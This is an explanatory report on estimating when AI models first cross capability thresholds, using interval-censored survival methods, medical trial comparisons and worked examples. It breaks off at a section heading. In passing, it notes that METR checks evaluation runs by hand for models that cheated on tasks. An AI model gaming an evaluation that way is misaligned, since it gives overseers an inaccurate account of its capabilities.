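# Estimating when AI models first cross capability thresholds under irregular evaluation schedules

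## What a crossing date is and why it is known only within an interval

A capability threshold is a stated level of performance that an AI model either reaches or does not. It may be a benchmark score, such as solving half the problems in a set of math questions, or a level of danger that a developer has defined in its safety framework. Developers, governments and forecasters want to know when models first reach these levels because they use the dates to estimate how fast AI improves and how far one company trails another. But an evaluation shows only whether a particular model passes on the day it is tested.

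A model line is one developer's successive models, treated as a single subject. Its crossing date is the first time it reaches a capability threshold, even if nobody tests it then. For example, a line might fail a test in March and pass the same test in September, with no tests in between. If both results are right, the line crossed after the March test and no later than the September one, but the two results give no reason to favor May over August. March is the last-fail date, September is the first-pass date, and the six months between them are the evaluation gap. A report that the line "reached the threshold in September" uses the first-pass date as the crossing date, which can make the crossing look later than it was but never earlier.

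Statisticians call an event interval-censored when they know only that it happened between two dates. The methods for analyzing such events come mostly from medicine, where a disease may develop between a patient's clinic visits in March and September. No published study appears to have applied these methods to the crossing dates of frontier AI models, so the definitions below are borrowed from statistics, with AI examples to show how they apply.

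### Six dates in the life of a model

A model can cross a threshold during training, finish training, enter use inside the company, be released publicly, be evaluated and have its result published, all on different days. Trend charts and news stories tend to use whichever of these dates is available.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company decided against releasing generally, reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. An early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026, and the card came out on April 7. In June, the wider public got Claude Fable 5, which Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) describes as a "defanged Mythos". If Mythos Preview was the first model to reach some threshold, Anthropic's staff may have had that capability in February, and the public had at best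 a restricted form of it in June. The February date is also uncertain, because Anthropic saves snapshots of a model during training and the card's results come from the final one unless otherwise noted. For most tests, the card therefore doesn't show whether the version that staff began using in February would have passed.

Mixing the dates can do real damage to a growth rate. Anthropic released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on February 5. Counted to the Mythos Preview card, the step between the two models took 61 days; counted to internal use, it took 19. The same improvement in scores looks more than three times as fast on the second count, which sets a public date for one model against an internal date for the other. (Opus 4.6 presumably had an internal life of its own before February 5.)

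For some thresholds, the date when the developer decides that a model has crossed also matters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in preparation. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High, so they provide the last fail. After more evaluations,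 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. The first pass could be dated to early August or to September 1, because "cannot rule out" is neither a pass nor a fail, and a careful analyst would probably repeat the analysis with each date. The crossing itself presumably happened earlier, at some point during training.

The developer determines how much of this an outsider can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026 and saw data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. It also gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of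 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes the difference to the unreleased models in its own data. The difference is small compared with the confidence interval.

The public cannot redo the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The internal and public frontiers have separate crossing dates, and the developer may know the internal one to within a narrow interval while everyone else has only a wide one.

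### The public frontier moves only on release days

The public frontier is the best performance among publicly released models at a given date. It stays constant between releases, even if laboratories' internal models improve, so it can cross a threshold only on a release date.

This makes the March-to-September problem much smaller. Suppose that the only releases came in March, May, July and September, that the March model failed and the September model passed, and that nobody tested the other two. The public frontier then crossed on the day of the May, July or September release. Testers can find the exact date by running the May and July models, even as late as December, provided that they can still get the same models. Uncertainty about the public frontier comes from releases that nobody tested and from tests that gave the wrong answer.

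"Release" needs a definition, though. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations and would reach paying ChatGPT users and API developers "in the coming days". OpenAI also withheld the strongest cyber capabilities from most users, and the cyber results in *Path to Astra* are for the model with special access, not its default form. The model that met the Critical threshold and the model most people could use had the same weights but different configurations, so the public frontier arguably did not cross this threshold that week.

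Anthropic similarly released one model in two forms, Fable 5 with safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Users can also lose access after a release, as Willison recounts happened when the US government placed Fable 5 under export controls three days after it came out. Dating the public frontier requires a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to take the first day a stated group of users could use a stated configuration.

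### Capabilities that grow during training

Training adjusts a model's weights over many thousands of small steps, but developers save a copy, called a checkpoint, only occasionally. A crossing within a training run has no release date to mark it, and it almost always falls between two checkpoints.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of small language models with public checkpoints. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from then until step 143,000. In one task, the model has to continue a repeated sequence, and it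 passes when it gives the correct token the highest probability. They define the "point of emergence" as the smallest step at which the model passes.

They could not observe *t*, so they estimated it as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passed and the one before it. They found these two checkpoints by binary search, which tests a checkpoint in the middle of the run, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. This takes about eight tests instead of 154.

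Models of the same size learned the task at quite different points in training depending on the seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million solved it, but at smaller sizes some runs had still not solved it when training ended. Those runs have a last fail at step 143,000 and no first pass.

### Censoring, survival and hazard

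A run that ends below the threshold is right-censored, meaning that the event had not happened by the last observation. In left censoring, the event had already happened by the first observation. Both also occur in medical data. *A discrete-time survival model to handle interval-censored covariates* (Kenny, Olivier and colleagues, 2025) sorts members of HIV cohorts into four groups by testing history, and each group has a counterpart among model lines.

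| HIV testing history | Model line | Crossing date lies in | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative test, then a positive one | Fails in March, passes in September | (March, September] | Interval censoring |
| First test already positive | Passes its first test, in March | (start, March] | Left censoring |
| Most recent test negative | Fails its most recent test, in September | (September, ∞) | Right censoring |
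| Never tested | Nobody has run the test on it | (start, ∞) | Missing data |

The notation (L, R], which excludes L and includes R, follows Rocke's (2025) lecture notes, *Interval and Double Censoring*. The line failed at L, so it had not crossed by then. It passed at R, and may have crossed that same day. Left censoring is the case where L is the start of the clock, and right censoring is the case where R is infinity. Medical studies also have irregular gaps between observations. In a breast-cancer study that Rocke works through, clinics saw patients every four to six months, but often at longer intervals as time went on or if the patient lived far away.

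All of this assumes that a crossing happens once and lasts. That is a safe assumption for HIV. Baherwani and colleagues made it for their Pythia runs, since binary search depends on it, and checked that it held on their tasks. It fails in other cases. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports 96 runs that trained mid-training checkpoints of the OLMo-2 language model further with random rewards. On a set of grade-school math problems, 35 of the runs reached 50% accuracy at one of the scheduled evaluations, but only 15 finished at or above it. All 15 dropped below 50% when the scoring required the proper answer format. For most of these runs, the crossing date depends on whether one dates the first crossing or the lasting one, and on whether the scoring is lenient or strict. This report uses the first crossing and treats the scoring rule as part of the threshold.

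Two functions describe how crossing dates are spread across many subjects. Write T for the crossing date of a subject picked at random. The survival function is

S(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the subject has not crossed by time t. The name comes from studies of death. Here a subject "survives" for as long as it stays below the threshold, so a falling curve means growing capability. The hazard is the rate at which subjects cross at time t among those that have not crossed yet:

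h(t) = lim (Δ → 0) P(t < T ≤ t + Δ | T > t) / Δ = f(t) / S(t),

where f is the probability density of T. Suppose that 60 of 100 training runs are still below the threshold at step 10,000, and that 6 of them cross during the next 1,000 steps. Then S(10,000) is 0.6 and the hazard is roughly 6/60, or 0.1 per 1,000 steps. The 40 runs that have already crossed do not count in the denominator. For the public frontier the picture is odder, since nothing can cross between releases and all the probability sits on the release days.

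S(t) need not fall to zero. Some of the small Pythia runs might never have learned the repetition task however long they trained, and right-censored data cannot distinguish these from runs that would have learned it later. Rocke makes the same point about a survey of first marijuana use among 191 California high school boys. The data are right-censored for the 79 who had not used it, some of whom never would.

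### What to count, and on which clock

A survival function describes a population, so an analyst has to decide what its members are. Model lines are the natural choice for questions about companies, but there are only a few at the frontier. Training runs that differ only in their random seed are much closer to the repeated, comparable subjects of a medical study, but they are affordable only for small models.

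Score levels on a benchmark, spaced ten points apart, can also be treated as subjects. If a model line scores 35% in March and 62% in September, the 40%, 50% and 60% levels all have the interval (March, September]. The 70% level is right-censored in September and, if March was the first test, the 30% level is left-censored in March. The two tests therefore give five observations, but these are far from independent, because a steadily improving line must pass 40% before 50% and one badly run test moves several intervals at once.

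A crossing date also depends on how time is measured. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction written for cancer research, stresses stating what the event is and when observation starts and ends. Calendar time suits questions about policy and competition, but a report using it still has to say which date it means. METR (2026), for example, plots each model's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Studies of learning instead measure time in training steps or in the number of tokens (word fragments) the model has been trained on. A third option is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer tests each time effective compute quadruples, its schedule is regular on a logarithmic compute scale but may be very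 irregular in calendar time.

Changing the time scale converts an interval's endpoints and keeps their order, but it changes which point is the midpoint. Between steps 1,000 and 64,000, the midpoint is step 32,500 on a linear scale and step 8,000 on a logarithmic one. Methods that use the midpoint as the crossing date therefore depend on the choice of scale, while the Turnbull estimator, which fits a survival function to the intervals without assuming its shape, is unaffected by it.

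Widely spaced checkpoints can also make crossings look simultaneous. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found that the ability to copy repeated sequences jumped at about 2.1 billion tokens in all five Pythia suites it examined, and attributed the agreement to their shared batch and context settings. That may well be right, but the checkpoint spacing could also explain the agreement. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so 2.1 billion tokens is step 1,000, the first public checkpoint after step 512. Runs that crossed anywhere between those two checkpoints would all get the same date.

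### Five invented model lines

A small invented data set illustrates these definitions. Time is measured in months, and all five lines are below the threshold at month 0.

| Model line | Last fail | First pass | Crossing date lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | month 3 | (0, 3] |
| A | month 2 | month 4 | (2, 4] |
| B | month 3 | month 6 | (3, 6] |
| C | month 5 | month 8 | (5, 8] |
| E | month 7 | none | (7, ∞) |

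Line D passed its first test, so it is left-censored, and the 0 in its interval is only the start of the time scale. Line E is right-censored at month 7. The tests are accurate, and the testers chose the dates without regard to how capable each line was likely to be. Real evaluators often violate this second condition. Its medical equivalent is that examination times are independent of the risk of the event, which *Regression models for interval censored data using parametric pseudo-observations* calls a standard assumption.

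Some of the survival function can be read from the table. At month 4, D and A have crossed, and C and E have not. B failed at month 3 and had its next test at month 6, so it may or may not have crossed by month 4. The share of lines still below the threshold at month 4 is therefore 3/5 or 2/5, and the table doesn't show which. At month 7 the uncertain line is C, and the share is 2/5 or 1/5. After month 8 only E is in question, and nobody has tested it since month 7.

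## How gaps between evaluations and late reporting shift estimated dates

An analyst who wants a single crossing date for each of the five invented model lines has to pick a point inside each interval. The median crossing (the third of the five) comes at month 3 with last-fail dates, month 4.5 with midpoints, and month 6 with first-pass dates. First-pass dates are the easiest to use because they are already recorded, but how long after the actual crossing they fall depends on the spacing of the tests.

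### The average delay

Suppose that evaluators test a model line every D months and that the date it crosses the threshold is unrelated to the test dates. The crossing is then equally likely to fall at any point between two consecutive tests, so the first pass comes between zero and D months after the crossing, and D/2 months after it on average. With tests every six months, first-pass dates are three months late on average, but any one of them can be up to six months late.

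Real gaps are rarely equal, and half the average gap is then too small a figure. Long gaps cover more of the calendar than short ones, so more crossings fall into them. Take gaps that alternate between 1 and 5 months. Only half of the gaps are long, but they take up five months out of every six. A crossing falls in a long gap with probability 5/6 and then waits 2.5 months on average, or in a short gap with probability 1/6 and waits half a month:

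(5/6 × 2.5) + (1/6 × 0.5) = 2.17 months.

Half the average gap would have been 1.5 months. For gaps of any lengths, the mean delay is

E[D²] / (2E[D]),

where E[D] is the average gap and E[D²] is the average of the squared gaps. In the example these are 3 and 13, and 13/6 is again 2.17. The same formula can take the form

(E[D] / 2) × (1 + Var(D) / E[D]²),

which is half the average gap times a factor that equals 1 when all gaps are equal and grows with their variance. Evaluators who run the same number of tests per year but bunch them together get later first-pass dates. Bus passengers have the same problem when buses bunch.

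The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists 15 dates from March 6, 2025 to May 8, 2026 when METR added results for new models. The gaps between them range from 1 to 72 days and average 31. By the formula, someone who started waiting on a random day in that period would have waited an average of 22 days for the next update, compared with 15 days for half the average gap. The wait for a particular model could be much longer, since METR skips some models entirely.

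The formula assumes that the timing of evaluations doesn't depend on the model's capabilities. If evaluators bring a test forward because they suspect a model can pass it, the delay may be much shorter.

### Medians and growth rates

When each model line has its own test dates, using the date of the first passed test as the crossing date moves the estimated median later by roughly the mean delay. When all lines share the same test dates, the estimated survival function can fall only on those dates, so the estimated median moves to the next one. With tests in months 4, 8 and 12, a true median of 7.9 months is estimated as 8, and a true median of 8.1 months is estimated as 12.

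A constant delay shifts the estimated dates but doesn't change the estimated growth rate. Suppose the best time horizon doubles every four months and every doubling is dated two months late. Because all the dates shift equally, the estimated doubling time is still four months, but on any given day the chart is half a doubling behind and shows a horizon about 29% too short.

The estimated growth rate shifts when the delay between crossing a threshold and its recorded date changes over time. Suppose evaluators test every six months at first and every month by the end, so the mean delay falls from 3 months to 0.5. Over 24 months, capability doubles six times, or once every 4 months. The starting level is dated to month 3 instead of month 0, and the final level to month 24.5 instead of month 24. The six doublings then seem to take 21.5 months, or 3.6 months each. Growth looks 12% faster than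 it was, entirely because testing became more frequent.

If the delay changes by δ months while the true crossings span L months, then

measured doubling time = true doubling time × (1 + δ/L).

Here δ is −2.5 and L is 24. The same fall in delay over only 12 months would give a doubling time of 3.2 months, so the distortion is larger over short windows, which claims of a recent speed-up in progress tend to rest on. A growing delay makes the doubling time look longer. If the delay rose from 0.5 months to 3 over the 24 months, the doubling time would appear to be 4.4 months.

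These figures use average delays, but a real data set has only one delay for each date. In the example, the first date may be up to six months late and the last up to one month late. The six doublings could therefore appear to take anywhere from 18 to 25 months, giving an estimated doubling time between 3.0 and 4.2 months. Without the dates of the failed tests, an analyst who estimates 3.6 months can't tell whether the true doubling time is 4 months.

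Plotting each model at its release date, as METR does, keeps the delay between release and testing from shifting the estimate. But if the first model to cross a threshold was never tested, the estimated date will still be the release date of a later model.

### When the midpoint is good enough

Midpoint imputation replaces each gap with its middle date and treats that date as observed. If crossings are equally likely at every point in a gap, the errors average out to zero for gaps of any length. This removes both the average delay and the false acceleration in the last example, but an individual date can still be wrong by up to half a gap in either direction.

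The midpoint of a gap between evaluations can be a poor estimate of the crossing date when crossing is more likely in some parts of the gap than others. Even a constant hazard causes a small error, because fewer model lines are left to cross late in the gap. With a hazard of 0.1 per month, lines that cross within a six-month gap do so after 2.7 months on average, so the midpoint is 0.3 months too late. In a twelve-month gap, the average is 4.8 months and the midpoint is 1.2 months too late, roughly four times the error in the six-month gap.

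When the hazard rises steeply between tests, the expected crossing date falls after the midpoint of the gap. If the chance of crossing grows in proportion to the time since the last failed test, the average crossing comes two-thirds of the way through the gap. For a six-month gap, that is four months after the failed test, one month later than the midpoint.

Public capability changes abruptly when a developer releases a model, so the midpoint between the last failed test and the first passed one can be a poor estimate of the crossing date. Suppose a developer's public model fails a test in mid-March, the developer releases a new model on August 20, and the new model passes in mid-September. The midpoint is in mid-June, when the developer's public models hadn't changed. The public crossing happened on August 20, which we can read from the release calendar without any statistics. The midpoint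 makes more sense for a developer's internal progress, which continues between releases, though a new training run may bring most of that improvement within a few weeks.

Midpoint imputation also understates uncertainty. A crossing that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a six-month gap has a standard deviation of 1.7 months around the midpoint. Software that treats the midpoint as an observed date leaves out this uncertainty, so its confidence intervals tend to be too narrow.

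### Evidence from medicine

Cancer researchers have long dealt with this problem when measuring progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. Doctors usually learn from a scan that a tumor has grown. The first scan that shows growth corresponds to the first pass, and the last scan without growth to the last fail.

In *When you look matters*, Panageas, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2007) warned that dating progression to the first scan that shows it overestimates median progression-free survival, and that a drug can look better only because its trial scanned patients less often. Their example was a trial of two drugs in 37 women with metastatic breast cancer, who had scans every nine weeks. According to Patient Care Online's *Progression-Free Survival Called Unsteady Endpoint for Cancer Trials*, the median was 10 weeks using the first scan showing progression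 (95% confidence interval 8 to 17), 5 weeks using the midpoint between that scan and the last one without progression (4 to 13), and 0 weeks using the last scan without progression (0 to 9).

A median of zero means that about half the women or more already had progression at their first scan. The trial therefore provides almost no information on when the median patient progressed within the first nine weeks. Panageas and colleagues concluded that the data could not establish which of the three medians was closest to the truth. Earlier scans would have settled this, but more patients on the same schedule would not have. The same applies when most model lines pass a capability threshold at their first test.

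One suggestion for trials with short survival times is to report the share of patients without disease progression at a fixed time, such as three months, instead of estimating when progression occurred. Evaluators could likewise test every model line on the same day and report how many pass.

A simulation, unlike a trial, can compare each method's estimates with the true dates. *Impact of Disease Progression Date Determination on Progression-free Survival Estimates* (Qi, Allen Ziegler and colleagues, 2012) made this comparison for advanced lung cancer under several scan schedules. Progression-free survival times were 11% to 30% too long when based on the first scan showing progression, and 8% to 29% too short when they ended one day after the last scan without it. Using the midpoint between those two scans gave errors of less than 1.5%. In the real trial data, midpoints also gave results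 similar to those of a method designed for interval-censored data. Qi and colleagues attributed this to frequent scans during treatment, when most patients' disease progressed. These conditions are close to the best case for midpoints, much closer than those of a model line tested once a year.

Comparisons across many trials show a larger apparent effect, inflated by other differences between the trials. In *Impact of the timing of tumor assessments on median progression-free survival*, Samaille, Moreau Bachelard and colleagues (2021) analyzed 97 randomized trials whose control groups, 14,229 patients in all, received no cancer drug. The planned first scan ranged from week 3 to week 16. Median progression-free survival was 2.22 months longer (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 3.06) for each month later that the first scan was planned. They present this as confirmation that scan timing can bias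 the results.

The effect is in the expected direction but seems too large. Postponing a scan by a month should delay detection by about a month at most, so something else probably contributes. The obvious candidate is that doctors schedule later scans for slower cancers. Within single groups of cancers, the slope was 1.08 months for chest tumors and 0.95 months for gastrointestinal tumors. Detection delay alone could explain these slopes if most patients got worse before their first scan, but the trials within each group also differed in other ways.

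*The frequency of assessment of progression in randomized oncology clinical trials* (Haslam, Gill and Prasad, 2021) provides better evidence that assessment schedules depend on the disease, based on 182 treatment comparisons from 163 articles.

| Time between scans | Progression-free survival, treated group | Overall survival, treated group | Hazard ratio for progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 weeks | 6.1 months | 14.6 months | 0.73 |
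| 8–9 weeks | 8.9 months | 19.8 months | 0.74 |
| Over 9 weeks | 15.0 months | 26.2 months | 0.76 |

The survival figures are averages of the trials' medians. Patients who were scanned less often also lived longer, and a scan schedule can't change the recorded date of a death. The longest gap between scans in any trial was 24 weeks, which would delay detection by 12 weeks on average, so the delay can't explain a difference of almost nine months in progression-free survival either. Most of the pattern must come from investigators scanning slow cancers less often, which is also how Haslam and colleagues interpret it.

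The hazard ratio in the last column, by contrast, hardly varied with scan frequency (p = 0.88). It divides the rate of progression in the treated group by the rate in the control group. If both groups are scanned on the same schedule, much the same delay affects both and largely cancels out of the comparison. Comparisons between developers lack this protection when their models are tested on different schedules.

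In Alzheimer's research the gaps are longer, often 12 or 18 months between visits. *Accounting for Interval-Censoring in Longitudinal Alzheimer's Datasets Improves Survival Modelling Estimates* (Fedyashov, 2021) simulated 500 people, 14% of whom went from a negative to a positive result for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease. It fitted two Weibull models, which describe a hazard that rises or falls steadily over time. The standard model dated each change to the visit that detected it, while the other allowed the change to have happened at any time since the previous visit.

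The interval-censored model came closer to the true survival function and to the true effects of traits such as age and sex. Ignoring the gaps can therefore distort estimates of what speeds a change up as well as when it happens. Fedyashov's conference abstract gives no figure for the improvement. By the D/2 rule, visits 12 to 18 months apart would make the standard model's dates 6 to 9 months late on average.

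### What late publication adds

Publication takes further time. If a model line has a test every six months and each result comes out two months after the test, the public learns of a crossing five months late on average. To evaluate a model, METR's staff have to set it up, try it on a small set of tasks, run each of the main tasks six times and check by hand for runs in which the model cheated. METR says this takes at least one to two weeks and warns that the wait before publication can be much longer.

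On a chart that plots models by release date, a late result is missing until it comes out, and then appears at the model's release date. The newest part of the chart is therefore always incomplete. Reporting delays cause errors when people date a crossing by when the result was published, or mistake the latest published result for the current state of the art.

Academic papers are often published long after the release of the models they study. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family named in a medical study and the study's publication. They could measure this for 5,775 studies. The average delay rose from 1.33 quarters (about 4 months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

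A delay that grows this much flattens a trend severely. Studies from the two ends of the period appeared 39 months apart, but on these averages their models came out only about 25 months apart. If capability doubled every 4 months by release date, it would seem to double only every 6.3 months by publication date. (This is arithmetic on the two averages, not a result from the study.)

Slow publishing explains only part of the lag, because many researchers start with an old model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of randomized trials tested a model family that no longer received new releases, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among studies of families still in active development, randomized trials lagged no more than other designs, although only 22 trials were in that group.

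### How far published research trails the frontier

Time since release is the same for a weak model and a strong model released on the same day. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) instead measured how far tested models fell short in capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. For each paper, they compared the highest-scoring model it tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

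The median shortfall was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, but only 3.52 points across the 746 papers with a stated testing date and a usable score. Most papers don't say when testing took place. Only 18.4% of those whose full text could be processed did. The rest were assigned a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later.

Epoch AI, the research organization behind the index, estimates that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 10.45 points is about 9 months of progress and 3.52 points is about 3 months. The same shortfall in a 2023 paper would correspond to more months, because the frontier moved more slowly before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

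Publication delay does not explain all of the lag, either. About a tenth of the papers have a shortfall of exactly 12.63 points, the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The conversion turns this into 11 months, but the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with that score came out in June 2023, three months after GPT-4, so the researchers used a weaker model when a stronger one was already available. Cost and access may explain why, but Gringras and Salahshoor do not estimate how much these factors or publication delay contribute to the lag.

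The median shortfall also depends greatly on the assumed test date. If we assume that testing took place on the day of publication wherever a paper gives no date, the median is 14.84 points. If we assume it took place a year earlier, the median is 3.83. The second figure is close to the 3.52 points for papers with stated dates, but that doesn't show that a year is the right assumption, because papers with stated dates are unusual. Among the medical papers, 28% gave a date, compared with 5% of the coding papers.

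The shortfall is measured on the day of the test, so publication delay adds to it. The shortfall on the day a paper comes out is probably closer to 14.84 points, or about 13 months at the same rate.

The shortfall also grew by 4.07 points per publication year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose from 126 points in March 2023 to 159 in March 2026, or about 11 points a year. The models in published papers would then have improved by only about 7 points a year. An estimate of the speed of AI progress based on this literature would therefore be a little over 60% of the true rate, though this is a rough calculation that combines two data sets.

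### A forecast that started from an old result

A much shorter delay can matter when people start from the latest result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours as of April 20.

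METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March but did not publish the result, an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, until May 8. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A model had therefore passed the public's year-end forecast before the date of the baseline, although METR had not yet published the result. The other two forecasts were less than half an hour above that result, a gap that growth would close in two to three weeks at one doubling every four months.

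Forecasters had other sources, including Anthropic's system card for the model, published on April 7, and some may have allowed for a high result from METR. But the experts' median is 2.3 times the baseline, and the same growth from 3 hours and 6 minutes would give about 7 hours by the end of 2026. The median expert in the survey gave a 50% chance that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030.

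## Estimating crossing times from intervals

First-pass dates, last-fail dates and midpoints all replace an interval with a single date. Estimators designed for interval-censored data keep the interval and use the survival function S(t), the probability that the crossing happens after time t. If a model line fails in month 3 and passes in month 6, the probability of that result is S(3) − S(6), the drop in S between the two tests.

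### The likelihood

The likelihood of a survival function S is the joint probability it assigns to all the test results. A line that last failed at L and first passed at R contributes S(L) − S(R). A line that has not crossed contributes S(L). A line that passed its first test, at R, contributes 1 − S(R), because L is then the start of the clock, where S equals 1.

The five invented lines have the intervals (0, 3] for D, (2, 4] for A, (3, 6] for B, (5, 8] for C and (7, ∞) for E. Their likelihood is

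[1 − S(3)] × [S(2) − S(4)] × [S(3) − S(6)] × [S(5) − S(8)] × S(7).

*Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* uses the same kind of product to estimate how long the virus remains in the semen of survivors in Sierra Leone.

Multiplying the likelihood terms is correct only if the thresholds' crossing times are independent of each other and the test dates carry no information about them. Crossing times for different score levels on a single benchmark are not independent, so entering the levels as separate subjects makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

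### The Turnbull estimator

The Turnbull estimator is the survival function with the highest likelihood, with no assumption about its shape. The first step in computing it is to find the innermost intervals, which run from some line's last fail to some line's first pass with no other endpoint in between. For the five lines, these are (2, 3], (3, 4], (5, 6] and (7, 8].

All the probability belongs in these four intervals. Probability placed between months 0 and 2, for example, would make only line D's result more likely. Moving it to (2, 3] keeps D's result just as likely and makes A's more likely, so the overall likelihood rises.

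The second step gives each innermost interval a starting probability of 1/4. For each line, it then divides one unit of weight among the innermost intervals inside that line's interval, in proportion to their current probabilities.

| Line | (2, 3] | (3, 4] | (5, 6] | (7, 8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | | | |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |
| B | | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| C | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| E | | | | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
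| Total ÷ 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The bottom row holds the new probabilities, and the next round starts from them. Line A's two intervals now have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, so they receive 0.6 and 0.4 of its weight. The second round produces 0.32, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.32, and the third 0.328, 0.172, 0.172 and 0.328. The probabilities converge to 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and another round leaves these values unchanged. For example, (2, 3] receives 1 from D and 2/3 from A, and the total of 5/3 divided by five lines is again 1/3. The likelihood has risen from 1/128 at the start to 1/108.

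Real data take more rounds. In the breast-cancer study that Rocke works through, the 46 patients treated with radiation alone have 32 distinct examination times between them. These reduce to 13 candidate intervals, 8 of which still have nonzero probability after 137 rounds.

The estimated share of lines still below the threshold is 2/3 at month 3, 1/2 from month 4 to month 5, 1/3 from month 6 to month 7, and zero from month 8. The likelihood is the same whether the curve falls early, late or steadily within an innermost interval. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* notes that the estimate is defined only at the boundaries, though a straight line between them can approximate it. The median crossing can therefore lie anywhere from month 4 to month 5, and no date in that range fits the data better than another.

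The usual alternative is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which handles right censoring but needs an exact date for every event. At each event date it multiplies the current survival estimate by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of events on that date and n is the number of subjects still under observation without an event. With no censoring, the result is the share of subjects that have not yet had the event. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to programs that solve logic problems, where the experimenters stopped some runs early.

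With first-pass dates, the Kaplan–Meier curve for the five lines falls to 4/5 at month 3, 3/5 at month 4 and 2/5 at month 6, so the median is month 6. With midpoints, the median is month 4.5. This is inside the Turnbull range, but its apparent precision comes from the choice of midpoint.

The Turnbull solution is easy to misread because it gives line B no chance of crossing between months 4 and 5, although B's own tests allow it. The probability is zero there because no innermost interval covers that month, and the estimator does not require neighboring months to have similar probabilities.

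The solution also has every line crossing the threshold by month 8, although nobody has tested E since month 7. This is because probability in (7, 8] helps to explain both C's result and E's, while probability after month 8 would help to explain only E's. The data from Rocke's radiation patients show the same effect on a larger scale. About 47% of the probability falls between months 46 and 48, after which the curve drops to zero. A published curve that ends this way may reflect the end of testing more than a burst of crossings.

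### Why five lines support no precise claim

Leaving out line B changes the answer substantially. With only the other four lines, half the probability falls in (2, 3] and half in (7, 8], so the median could be anywhere from month 3 to month 7.

The likelihood also gives a measure of uncertainty. A common 95% interval includes every value whose likelihood is at least about 15% of the maximum, after everything else is adjusted to fit as well as possible. For the share of lines still below the threshold at month 4, this interval runs from 8% to 92%. The range is rough because the 15% rule relies on large samples.

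More lines would reduce the error of a Turnbull curve, but more slowly than for most statistics. As *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops* explains, the error generally shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes a sample eight times as large. For an ordinary average, a sample four times as large is enough. The usual square-root rate returns if all possible test dates come from a fixed, finite list, or if the data include enough exactly observed crossing dates.

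Confidence limits usually come from the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the subjects, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve to each. A new sample drawn from five lines contains only 3.4 different lines on average, so each curve is fitted to very little data.

Estimated event times can be imprecise even with hundreds of subjects. *Time to first recurrent thrombosis in adults with thrombotic antiphospholipid syndrome* followed 355 patients with a disorder that causes blood clots, for 6.6 years on average. The date of a new clot was interval-censored for 99 patients, left-censored for 28 and right-censored for 228. The estimated median time to a new clot was uncertain by 2.6 years either way, about a fifth of its value, even with a model that assumed the shape of the survival curve.

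### Assuming a shape

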